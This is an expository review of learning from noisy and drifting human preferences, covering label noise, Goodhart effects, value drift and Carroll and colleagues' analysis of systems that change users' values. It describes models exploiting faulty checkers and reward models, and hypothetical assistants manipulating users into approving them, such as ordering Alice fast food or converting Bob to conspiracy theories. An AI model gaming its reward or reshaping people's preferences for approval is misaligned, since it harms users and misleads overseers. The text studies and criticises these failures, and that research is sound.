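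If such comparisons are a tenth of the data and the flip rate is 10% elsewhere, the average flip rate is 16%. According to the formula, about twice as many labels would make up for that, but they would do so only for the other nine tenths of the data.

When Wu flipped a random 30% of labels, the smaller reward model disagreed with a counterpart trained on clean labels on about 20% of test pairs. When Wu instead flipped the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins, it disagreed on 40%. People also make most of their errors on close pairs, but those errors should do less damage than Wu's flips. Wu flipped every one of the close pairs, whereas someone who can't tell two answers apart will still choose correctly about half the time.

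Li and colleagues ran similar tests on simulated robots, using a program that gave the preferences and got 10% to 40% of them wrong. A leading method for filtering out wrong labels, built for errors that fall evenly, did much worse in some settings when the errors depended on what the robot was doing. Methods with no filter did better in most of the settings. This kind of filter flags labels that don't fit the general pattern, so errors that follow their own pattern are harder to detect. For a simulated walker, though, errors tied to forceful movements were easier to handle than random ones.

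### Picking the best of many noisy scores

Even purely random error has a second cost, because training favours whatever scored highest and high scores are partly luck. Suppose an answer's score S is its true value V plus noise X, where V and X are independent, normally distributed and zero on average. Then

E[V | S = s] = s × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

V's share of the variance in scores is also its expected share of any particular score.

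Suppose the shop's chatbot drafts 100 replies, one person rates each of them, and the shop keeps the one with the highest score. If the true values and the rating errors both have a variance of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be about 3.55. The expected true value of that reply is half as much, about 1.77. That is still much better than the average reply, which is worth 0, though with perfect ratings the shop would have kept a reply worth 2.51 on average.

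With four ratings per reply, the variance of the noise in each average falls to 0.25 and the winner's expected value rises to 2.24. Using the same 400 ratings on 400 different replies would give 2.10.

Noise of this kind never makes further search harmful, but heavy-tailed error can. Suppose that a fault in the reward model also adds 50 points to the score of one reply in a hundred, at random. If the shop searches ten replies, usually none is affected, and the winner's expected true value is about 1.0. If it searches a hundred, there is a 63% chance that at least one is affected, and an affected reply wins however bad it is. The winner's expected true value therefore falls to about 0.8.

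*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general result about errors that are independent of true value. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the error is heavy-tailed and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of true value, outputs with extremely high scores are on average no better than outputs chosen at random. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, average true value keeps rising with the score.

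### Remedies and what they assume

The simplest remedy is to ask several people about each pair. At a flip rate of 0.3, the majority of three people is wrong 21.6% of the time and the majority of five 16.3%, assuming that people err independently. If all three believe the same false promise, their agreement is not evidence that they are right. AI judges also make correlated errors. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent votes. For training a reward model, it is usually better to collect three labels on three different pairs than three on the same pair. At a flip rate of 0.3, one majority verdict from three people contains about two thirds as much information as three separate labels. Some repeats are still worth collecting, because they are needed to estimate the flip rate.

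Raters also differ in reliability, and Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating how much. It first treats the majority answer as correct and calculates how often each rater disagrees with it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. In the simplest version, a rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4, so one rater of the first kind outvotes two of the second.

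The basic method assumes that each item has a true answer, that raters' errors are independent given that answer, and that each rater is equally reliable on every item of the same kind. A minority with different values will therefore look unreliable and lose influence. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every consistency test while measuring the wrong thing. They also note that nobody has yet shown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent raters improves the reward models trained on the remaining labels.

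Noise-robust losses weaken the effect of a surprising label on a reward model. Suppose the model gives A a 99% chance of being preferred and a person picks B. The ordinary penalty is −ln 0.01 = 4.6, which pulls the scores hard towards B. If the developer builds in a flip rate of 10%, the predicted chance of that choice becomes 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.8%, and the penalty falls to 2.2. The reward model can then treat some labels as mistakes. But the developer has to know the flip rate, and this simple version assumes the rate is the same for every comparison. Gupta and Joshi describe a test of a related correction for checkers, in which the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes. The correction failed even when the researchers supplied the true error rates.

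The last common remedy limits how far the policy may move from where it started. Training maximises

E[U] − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where U is the reward model's score, π is the policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the limit. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ. The idea is that the reward model is most accurate near the behaviour that people rated.

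Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty doesn't protect against heavy-tailed error. Suppose the starting policy produces a certain absurd reply once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it at 10,000. If training makes the reply appear once in a thousand times, the average score rises by about 10, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.006. Picking the best of 100 replies produces a divergence of about 3.6. The penalty therefore hardly discourages the absurd reply, and true value doesn't improve.

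They also checked whether existing reward models have heavy tails. The scores of two open models looked mostly light-tailed, and text the researchers optimised for a high score gained very little reward relative to how unlikely it was. Their reassuring theorems require errors to be independent of true value, though, and they caution that real errors probably are not. Capping the reward would rule out enormous errors. A five-star scale does this automatically, but it also understates real disasters.

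When errors are systematic, a learner needs some information from outside the ratings. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with a perfect one at every tenth training step, and the runs that had stalled before mostly recovered. Runs that had collapsed needed the perfect checker at every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the habit that fooled the faulty checker and learned to combine it with correct answers.

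## How can a learner keep up when people's values drift?

Collecting more ratings reduces random error only if the ratings all measure the same thing. If customers' values change over a year, the year's average rating may not fit what they want in December, because January's ratings reflect what they wanted in January. In the simplest case, the system does nothing to cause the drift, as when customers get used to better televisions.

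### Changed minds, careless answers and new raters

A customer who gives five stars in January and three in March may have changed their mind or clicked carelessly. A third rating helps to tell which. After a lasting change, May's rating should resemble March's more than January's. If the customer's opinion is fixed and the ratings scatter around it, March's rating predicts May's no better than January's does. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a test:

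expected third answer = α + β[φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

A φ near 1 indicates lasting change, and a φ of 0.5 indicates a settled opinion with temporary fluctuations.

Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, applied a refined version of the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which American participants answered three times, about two years apart. Testing three groups of participants separately gave 536 cases. Settled opinions fitted the answers better in 71% of cases and lasting change in 16%, with the rest unclear, even though the test favours lasting change when only a few people show it. However, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites longer-running surveys in which people's attitudes did change after major life transitions.

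Public opinion can move a long way even if few people change their minds. In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, the view was so rare that researchers dropped the question from the survey. Kiley and Vaisey's results mostly support the theory that such shifts happen as younger generations replace older ones. How fast opinion moves depends on the issue. Strimling, Vartanova and colleagues note that American opinion on gay rights has moved dramatically, while opinion on abortion rights has barely moved.

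A population's values can shift because its members change their minds or because new people join. If only the membership changes, a reward model for one customer doesn't need to discard any old judgements, but a model of the whole public does. To tell the two kinds of change apart, a developer has to follow the same people over time and compare them with newcomers.

### Drift over days and months

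Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, and people changed their answers to them about 6% to 20% of the time. Noise could explain these changes, but if it were the only cause, two sessions should disagree equally often whether they are one day or ten days apart. The researchers fitted a model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

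Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and we can't tell which from their choices. Tiredness is plausible, since *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined people who each labelled 200 images in one sitting and found 18 whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves. So a trend over time doesn't by itself show that anyone's values have changed.

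The largest body of evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on models whose versions never changed. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% of the total over the period, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which was still about 1.6 points a month after the researchers controlled for prompt content.

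New voters were harsher than earlier ones from their first vote, by 1.25 points for each month later that they arrived. But voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation. (The researchers identified voters by network address, which may not always be one person.)

When voters picked a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model as often at the end as at the start. Only their absolute judgements drifted, and that may not reflect a change in values. The voters may have raised their standards, or they may have become better at spotting flaws, in which case their later votes were more accurate.

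Chen and colleagues also removed most of the drift. For each model, they estimated the monthly change from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's results. This cut the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A shop could do the same by regularly asking customers to rate the same few saved conversations.

### How many old judgements to keep

Suppose each judgement has random error with variance s², and the true value moves by d from one judgement to the next. A learner averages the last w judgements to estimate the current value. The random error of the average has variance s²/w. The judgements in the window are on average about w/2 steps old, so the average is out of date by about dw/2. Adding the variance to the square of this bias gives

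expected squared error ≈ s²/w + d²w²/4

The first term falls as the window grows and the second rises. The total is smallest where its slope is zero:

−s²/w² + d²w/2 = 0, so w³ = 2s²/d²

With s = 1 and d = 0.01, w³ is 20,000 and the best window is about 27 judgements.

| Judgements averaged | Error from noise | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| 27 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.055 |
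| 100 | 0.010 | 0.250 | 0.260 |

The same formula works for Chatbot Arena. If each vote has a 17.1% chance of being "both are bad", that yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 0.142. If a developer collects 1,000 votes a month and the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 1.71 points a month, the best window is about 990 votes, or about one month. An average over a full year would have a random error of about 0.3 points, but it would lag the current share by about 10 points.

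Collecting judgements faster helps when values drift, but less than when they are fixed, where ten times as many ratings cut the expected squared error to a tenth. If ratings of drifting values come in ten times as fast, d falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per judgement. The best window grows to 126 judgements but covers less than half as much time, and the expected squared error falls from 0.055 to 0.012, a little over a fifth of its earlier value.

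Developers rarely know d, but *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023) proves that a program can choose a window almost as good as the best one without knowing d. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) describes one such program, which starts with only the latest observation and adds older ones as long as a statistical condition holds.

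### Discounting, selective forgetting and alarms

Discounting reduces a judgement's weight gradually as it ages, whereas a sliding window gives it full weight until it drops out. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) added discounting to DPO, a method that trains a chatbot directly on recorded comparisons. Their version, *non-stationary DPO*, lets the scores in the Bradley-Terry model change with time and multiplies the penalty for each comparison by γ raised to the power of its age. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 14 steps old counts about half as much as a new one, and one 50 steps old counts 8% as much.

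Their mathematical guarantee requires a date on every comparison, some data from every period and a known upper limit on how far preferences have moved in total. Within that limit, preferences may change gradually or all at once. Halving the error bound takes about 16 times as much data, compared with four times when preferences are fixed.

Son and colleagues simulated a gradual change from American survey opinions to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Non-stationary DPO predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to the prompt barely helped ordinary DPO. In another experiment, one reward model supplied the preferences up to a certain date and a different one supplied them afterwards. Non-stationary DPO's advantage reached 20 points when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences, but it was small or absent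 when the switch was milder. The preference changes in all these experiments were simulated, and in one set the researchers calculated γ from the date of the switch, which a real developer wouldn't know.

Sliding windows and discounting phase out what was learned about every preference at the same rate, although a customer who starts to want longer answers probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes a program that chooses which of several chatbots' answers to show each user. The program tracks its uncertainty about different features of the answers. When a rating is far from what it predicted, it raises its uncertainty only about that answer's features, which leads it to try alternatives there. In tests based on 1,500 people's ratings, with simulated changes of preference, it beat sliding windows and discounting by 3 to 10 points. However,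 it raised its uncertainty in this way in about 40% of interactions, so it must often react to errors unrelated to drift.

A learner can also keep all its data until it detects a change, then start again. *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (2022) describes an algorithm that finds the best option from pairwise comparisons, then keeps comparing it with each rival and resets when the results shift. Smaller shifts take more votes to detect. Suppose a learner resets when support for an option changes by three standard errors. Detecting a fall from 60% to 40% takes about 110 votes before the change and 110 after it. A fall from 60% to 50% takes about 440 on each side.

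*Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead proposes restarting a learner when its total reward has dropped so far that relearning looks worthwhile. In the paper's tests, this got more reward than restarting on a fixed schedule. The rule could work badly when the reward comes from human ratings. On Chatbot Arena, voters' approval of unchanged models fell while their preferences between those models stayed the same, so a learner that restarted whenever approval fell would discard a ranking that was still correct.

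### Values over centuries

A system trained on American opinion in 1972 would have learned from many people who wanted to ban interracial marriage. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn that AI systems could entrench the moral blind spots of their time, and ask whether such systems could learn from past changes in values. To represent the people of each century from the 13th to the 21st, they trained Llama 3 models further on texts from that century. They described each model's values with 19 numbers, based on its answers to about 5,000 questions.

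They then set other models two tasks, moving forward a century at a time. In the first, a model had to match the values of the current century. In the second, it scored higher for being close to the values of later centuries. (A third task let the model influence the simulated people.) Some models were trained on each century's preferences, and others on preferences extrapolated from past ones.

The better strategy depended on the training algorithm. With DPO, following current preferences scored highest even on the prediction task, at 31.7 compared with 31.3 for the best extrapolation. With a separate reward model, the best extrapolation scored 29.5 and following current preferences scored 23.3. Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and say their historical models reflect each century's trends only to a limited extent.

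One reason may be that Llama 3 had already learned from modern text. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that models adapted in this way may carry present-day norms into the past. A cleaner alternative is to train only on old text. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) uses a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) published before 1930, and collects its moral verdicts on questions from later opinion polls. But *Chronologic* (2026) points out that it isn't clear whether a model trained on old texts represents how the people who wrote them thought.

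Forecasts for particular issues are easier to check. Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development* summarises a study of 74 issues that found that opinions gain ground faster the more strongly they are tied to arguments about fairness and harm. In *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) used this theory to forecast the results of the 2020 General Social Survey before their release, as well as opinion up to 2030. Language models are less promising forecasters. *ChronoCulture* (2026) tested six of them on past surveys and found that their answers for different years were too alike. When attitudes had changed a lot, the models captured the direction of the shift better than its size.

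Even an accurate forecast of people's values wouldn't settle what a system should do, because people can come to accept things that aren't right. Following current values lets people correct the system as they go, but the system will also follow changes that come from fatigue or fashion. It could instead keep its earlier values until somebody finds out why people's answers have changed. Keswani and colleagues think the right response depends on the reason for the change, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of methods for updating language models, likewise treats the problem as deciding which values to preserve, update or apply only in certain contexts.

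### What waiting for the outcome costs

Hindsight ratings are better informed, but the wait gives the judge's values time to move. Suppose that a customer who waits h days can still misjudge the outcome by up to 0.9ʰ, and that what they want moves by 0.01 a day on the same scale. Measured against what they wanted on the day of the purchase, the error can be as large as

0.9ʰ + 0.01h

This is 0.70 after four days, falls to a minimum of 0.32 after about 22 days, and rises to 0.60 after 60 days. If people's values changed a tenth as fast, the best wait would be about 44 days.

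A developer who wants to serve customers as they are now may welcome a rating that reflects their newer values. But the rating is still about a conversation from two months ago. The shop may have retrained the chatbot since then, and it may no longer sell the televisions discussed.

If the developer wants the values people had on the day of purchase, it can estimate them from ratings given both before and after that day. *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) similarly estimates the strength of sports teams by combining match results from neighbouring dates. If the ratings are spread evenly before and after the day of purchase, the effects of steady drift cancel out.

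The shop can also try to separate what customers have learned from how they have changed. Both times, it could ask them to rate a written description of another television that lists all its faults, so they have nothing new to learn about it. If that television's average rating falls from 4.2 to 4.0 while the rating of their own purchase falls from 4.5 to 3.0, then about 0.2 of the 1.5-point fall is probably drift. This assumes that any change in taste affects the ratings of both televisions equally.

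The customer can judge a simulated outcome without waiting for the real one, so their values have little time to change. But they judge that future outcome by today's values, and can't say how they will feel about the purchase if those values change.

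## Whose judgement counts when a person's values have changed?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. It soon starts ordering her fast food. A year later, Alice is content with how she eats and gives the assistant five stars.

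Waiting for the outcome does not expose this problem. Even if Alice knows exactly what her diet may do to her, and her rating is sincere and accurate by her present values, the Alice who first asked for help would have been horrified, and the assistant is the reason she no longer is. Statistical methods for tracking drift would adjust to her new values regardless of how she came to hold them.

The example comes from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, in which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve.

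### A decision problem in which the reward can change

Reinforcement learning usually assumes a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and a reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add a set Θ of *cognitive states* and call the result a *dynamic-reward Markov decision process*:

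M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩, where T gives the probability of (sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁) after (sₜ, θₜ, aₜ)

A cognitive state θ includes everything in the person that affects how they judge events, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can earn different rewards from the same person at different times. Since T now covers the person as well as the world, an action can change θ. (In the hindsight formulas for the shop, θ stood for preferences that never changed.)

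In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing turns him back.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Reward from natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Reward from influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob always wants to see it, even if he stopped being one, so no policy is best by both reward functions. Carroll and colleagues call a problem *normatively ambiguous* when no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have.

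Now suppose the system maximises Bob's approval as he feels it at each step. Over H steps, doing nothing earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every time earns −100 at the first step, which natural Bob judges, and 100 at each of the other H − 1 steps, for a total of 100H − 200. Doing nothing earns more over two steps (20 against 0), but influencing Bob earns more over any longer horizon, because his initial objection counts only once. Over three steps, influencing him earns 100 against 30, and over ten it earns 800 against 100.

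Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where the person can change only once, permanently and predictably. If the best long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best without it, every optimal policy will change the person over a long enough horizon.

### Are Bob's numbers fair?

A defender of felt approval could reply that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist, because he gets 100 a step instead of 10. If natural Bob hated the idea enough, he would have given it a lower score than −100.

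Carroll and colleagues answer that this gives each Bob a reason to keep making his scores more extreme to outweigh the other's. Over ten steps, natural Bob could protect himself by changing his −100 to −1,000, since influencing him would then earn −100 in total and leaving him alone would earn 100. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his +100 to +200, which would make influence worth 800 again. Adding up the scores also assumes that a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute.

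A second example shows a worse problem with summing the scores. Suppose a person in their original state gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and in their changed state gives 25 and 20. In both states, the person would rather be left alone. But over ten steps, leaving them alone scores 50 in total, while influencing them nine times and then stopping scores 185, because the changed person gives higher scores for everything. A system that maximises felt approval will therefore do something the person objects to both before and after the change.

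Taking the person's state of mind as an input to a single reward function would not by itself solve this, because the developer would still have to decide which state of mind to use for judging each action. Using the current one each time gives the same sum as before, which an agent maximises by converting Bob.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make that decision. Besides Bob, they use three people as examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would be unhappy as a poet. A reader enjoys clickbait at first, then becomes disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer could nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but when she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired.

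The table shows what an optimal system would do over a long horizon if each person starts in their original state.

| Objective | Values used to score each step | Bob | Derek | Reader | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those held at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step | Nudges her |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet | Shows news | Nudges her |
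| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at that step, with no influence allowed | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her alone |
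| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | One set that the developer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All sets the person could have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her alone |

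An agent that maximises the sum of **real-time rewards** would convert Bob. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to doing this, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at the time. Using real-time rewards does protect Derek from being made an unhappy poet, because he would then give −10 at every step.

**Final reward** has the same appeal as a hindsight rating, but it gives a system the most freedom to change people. Even over a single step, converting Bob earns +100 because the converted Bob judges the outcome, while leaving him alone earns only +10. The calculation leaves out natural Bob's −100. In Derek's case, the optimal system keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, apparently so that he recovers his old ambition in time to approve of having been a poet.

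Hindsight training for the shop's chatbot has the same weakness. If the chatbot has talked the customer out of wanting 8K, the customer will judge the delivery by preferences the chatbot has influenced.

**Initial reward** removes the system's direct incentive to make people easier to please, but it can cause *reward lock-in*. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his values, the system gets the most reward by keeping him one. If he changes his mind by chance, it gets the most reward by changing it back. Collecting new judgements regularly may not help, because a locked-in Bob's new judgements will reflect the same values. A therapy chatbot that uses initial reward could keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that the user endorsed on the first day but would otherwise have come to question.

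Optimising initial reward doesn't reliably preserve people's values either. Making Derek a poet best satisfies his original ambition, but it also makes him dislike being one. A system that keeps pursuing that ambition leaves him permanently unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has.

**Natural shifts reward** is meant to avoid lock-in. It scores each step using an estimate of the values the person would have developed without the system. Without the system, Derek would have kept his ambition, so the system still pushes him into poetry. This objective also doesn't reward the system for helping people improve on the values they would have reached by themselves.

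**Constrained real-time reward** maximises felt approval, but only among policies under which the person's values develop exactly as they would have without the system. Neither Bob nor Derek comes to harm. But a tutor or a therapist could hardly work under this rule, because their job is to change how people think.

**Myopic reward** counts only the next step. Converting natural Bob immediately lowers the reward by 100, so the system doesn't do it, but it will feed him conspiracy theories if he already believes them. It also shows the reader clickbait, because the disillusionment comes later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

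It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Suppose a recommender always picks the video with the highest predicted viewing time for the whole session, and its developers keep retraining the predictions on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, the recommender will end up with the same policy as a system trained to plan ahead. Similarly, ordinary RLHF for chatbots resembles myopic reward if each reply counts as one step, and final reward if each word counts as a step and the rater judges the whole reply at the end. In RLHF, though, the person the chatbot learns to influence is the paid rater.

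**Privileged reward** uses one set of values throughout, which works if it's the right set. One well-known candidate is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody can put a real person in that state and ask them. The person also may not keep the chosen values, as Derek's case shows when the developer chooses his ambition.

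**ParetoUD** (the letters stand for "unambiguous desirability") allows a policy only if every set of values the person could have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

Here EU_θ is the expected total reward according to θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that can't be improved by any θ's standards without getting worse by another's, so it never has to weigh one self's reward against another's. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but they and the undecided Taylor agree that choosing neither is worst, so the system may encourage either. In Bob's case, only inaction passes.

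### Is every option either harmful or useless?

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are enough to show the risk, because one counterexample proves that an objective isn't safe everywhere. Excessive caution is harder to assess. In the table, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD never lead to anything that the researchers consider undesirable. Most of the examples involve influence that people would want to avoid, so doing nothing loses little. How much it would lose in practice depends on how many real situations are like Taylor's, and we can't learn that from invented cases.

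ParetoUD doesn't always stop an assistant from influencing a person, either. In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one less than he aims for. An assistant can make him more anxious about dehydration so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, and Carroll and colleagues say it's hard to tell whether it should.

Their best argument applies even to objectives nobody has thought of yet. Nudging Diana earns −100 from her while she is tired and +100 once she is energised, exactly the same numbers as in Bob's case. A rule that uses only the mathematical structure has to treat the two alike, so it can't satisfy anyone who thinks the system should leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. However, people who put Diana's autonomy first would leave her alone too, and for them a cautious rule gets both cases right.

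Most people who want to treat Bob and Diana differently would probably point to how each of them changed. The model leaves this out because its reward functions score events and can't directly express a preference about moving from one set of values to another, such as "I don't want anyone to turn me into a conspiracy theorist". Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding such *meta-preferences*, in which case Bob's and Diana's numbers might no longer match.

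### Later proposals

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) turns one meta-preference into a rule. The rule compares how a person's preferences develop under the system with how they would develop under a baseline policy. B limits the total divergence over a period, and δ limits the shift in any single step. With B at zero, this is close to the constrained objective above, while a larger B would leave a tutor some room to change a student's preferences. A developer who can't observe preferences directly can instead compare what people choose in a fixed situation.

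A cap like this makes sense if large, fast changes are the most dangerous. But it measures only how far a person's values have moved, not whether they have changed for the better. If the cap lets a tutor awaken an interest in history, it also lets a recommender awaken an equally strong interest in conspiracy theories. The baseline is also a matter of judgement, and *Constructive Alignment* accepts that it depends on culture and on a person's stage of development.

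*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalised assistants target the user's current preferences, and cites Kanwal and Tran's argument that alignment should be about regulating how AI systems affect the development of people's preferences in the long term. Keswani and colleagues found that people's choices about kidney patients shifted between sessions, and they distinguish "legitimate" from "illegitimate" changes. A system should follow later choices that reflect better-formed preferences, but it might be better to ignore a change if people have merely stopped considering all the information. They also suggest asking users which preference they consider ideal, although that answer could change too.

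### Changing selves in philosophy

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The book contrasts a *self-interest theory*, on which people should do what is best for them over their whole lives even if it conflicts with what they want now, with a *present-aim theory*, on which their reasons for acting come from their present aims and future desires have no special weight. Parfit doubted that anyone could assess a life "timelessly", since every assessment is made from some point within it.

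One of Parfit's examples resembles Alice's case. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will one day inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise never to do so, even if he later begs her to. In middle age he begs her to revoke it. If she thinks of the young man as the one she made the promise to, the older man may be unable to release her from it. An assistant that followed initial reward would always side with the young man. This is lock-in too, but the person asked for it, as Alice did when she told the assistant to refuse her later requests.

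Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a joint decision. His post *Choosing for Changing Selves I* explains that future selves count because the decision affects them, and that past selves may have a claim because their sacrifices put the present self where it is. A University of Bristol summary of the project describes the method as a weighted average of the selves' utilities, and says the book is mainly concerned with how to set the weights.

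The result in Bob's case depends on the weights. If influenced Bob has a weight of w and natural Bob has 1 − w, one step of conspiracy theories is worth 200w − 100 and one step of nothing is worth 10 − 110w. Conspiracy theories are worth more whenever w is above about 0.35, so equal weights are enough to convert him. This is a crude use of the theory, which is about people's own decisions and not about a system that can create new selves who favour its choices. Carroll and colleagues also worry that people who reassess the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans.

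Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is about *adaptive preferences*, which adjust to what a person can get without the person intending it. In the fable, the fox can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster contrasts this with deliberately shaping one's own character, and asks why satisfying people's wants should be the measure of a good society if those wants have shrunk to fit what is available. A shop that doesn't sell 8K televisions has the same reason as the fox to decide that 8K doesn't matter, and its chatbot can pass that idea on to customers.

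Donald Bruckner replied in 2009 that many adaptive preferences are rational. People who lose the use of their legs and come to love chess are adapting to what is possible, and it would be odd to discount their enjoyment for that reason. Bruckner separates good adaptive preferences from bad ones by whether the person endorses them.

### Can later consent justify an act?

Philosophers have debated a similar question about *paternalism*, or interfering with people's freedom for their own good. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* described parents' restrictions as a kind of bet that the child will later see that they were wise. In *Justifying Paternalism*, Carter (1977) based a general theory on consent, which could come before or after the interference, or even be a disposition to consent on learning the facts. Her earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), includes an exception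 that fits Bob's case exactly: consent doesn't justify the act if the interferer obtained it by "warping" the person's preferences.

Critics objected to the idea that later consent can justify an earlier act. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, found it "surpassingly mysterious" how consent today could give up a right that somebody violated yesterday. He later added that lightning might strike the person before they consented, so whether the act was moral would depend on chance. Tziporah Kasachkoff (1994) asked what happens when people are grateful at first but regret it later, and how many changes of mind should count.

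*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang, 2009) answers that each of these problems also affects consent given in advance. People also waver before an operation, and a surgeon may have good evidence that a patient agreed when the patient did not. If it's enough for the surgeon to have reasonably expected consent, the same should hold for someone who drags a stranger off an unsafe bridge and reasonably expects them to agree afterwards.

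This answer works less well for a trained system. The rescuer on the bridge predicts what the stranger will think, but a system rewarded for later approval can make its prediction come true by changing the person. The better it is at changing people, the more reasonable its expectation of approval becomes.

Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws somebody's bag into a river just after a poisonous scorpion has crawled into it. The owner can be glad and still demand compensation. Consenting means not minding the act, in the sense of giving up any such claim. By this standard, a five-star rating measures gratitude. A customer might love the new television and still resent how the chatbot sold it, so a shop that wants to know about consent would have to ask about the persuasion separately.

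Chwang argues that a person's opinion before brainwashing should outweigh their opinion afterwards. This gives the right answer for Bob, but not for children raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion. Chwang judges these children's approval by whether its cause bypassed their reason, and leaves it to others to say exactly which causes do.
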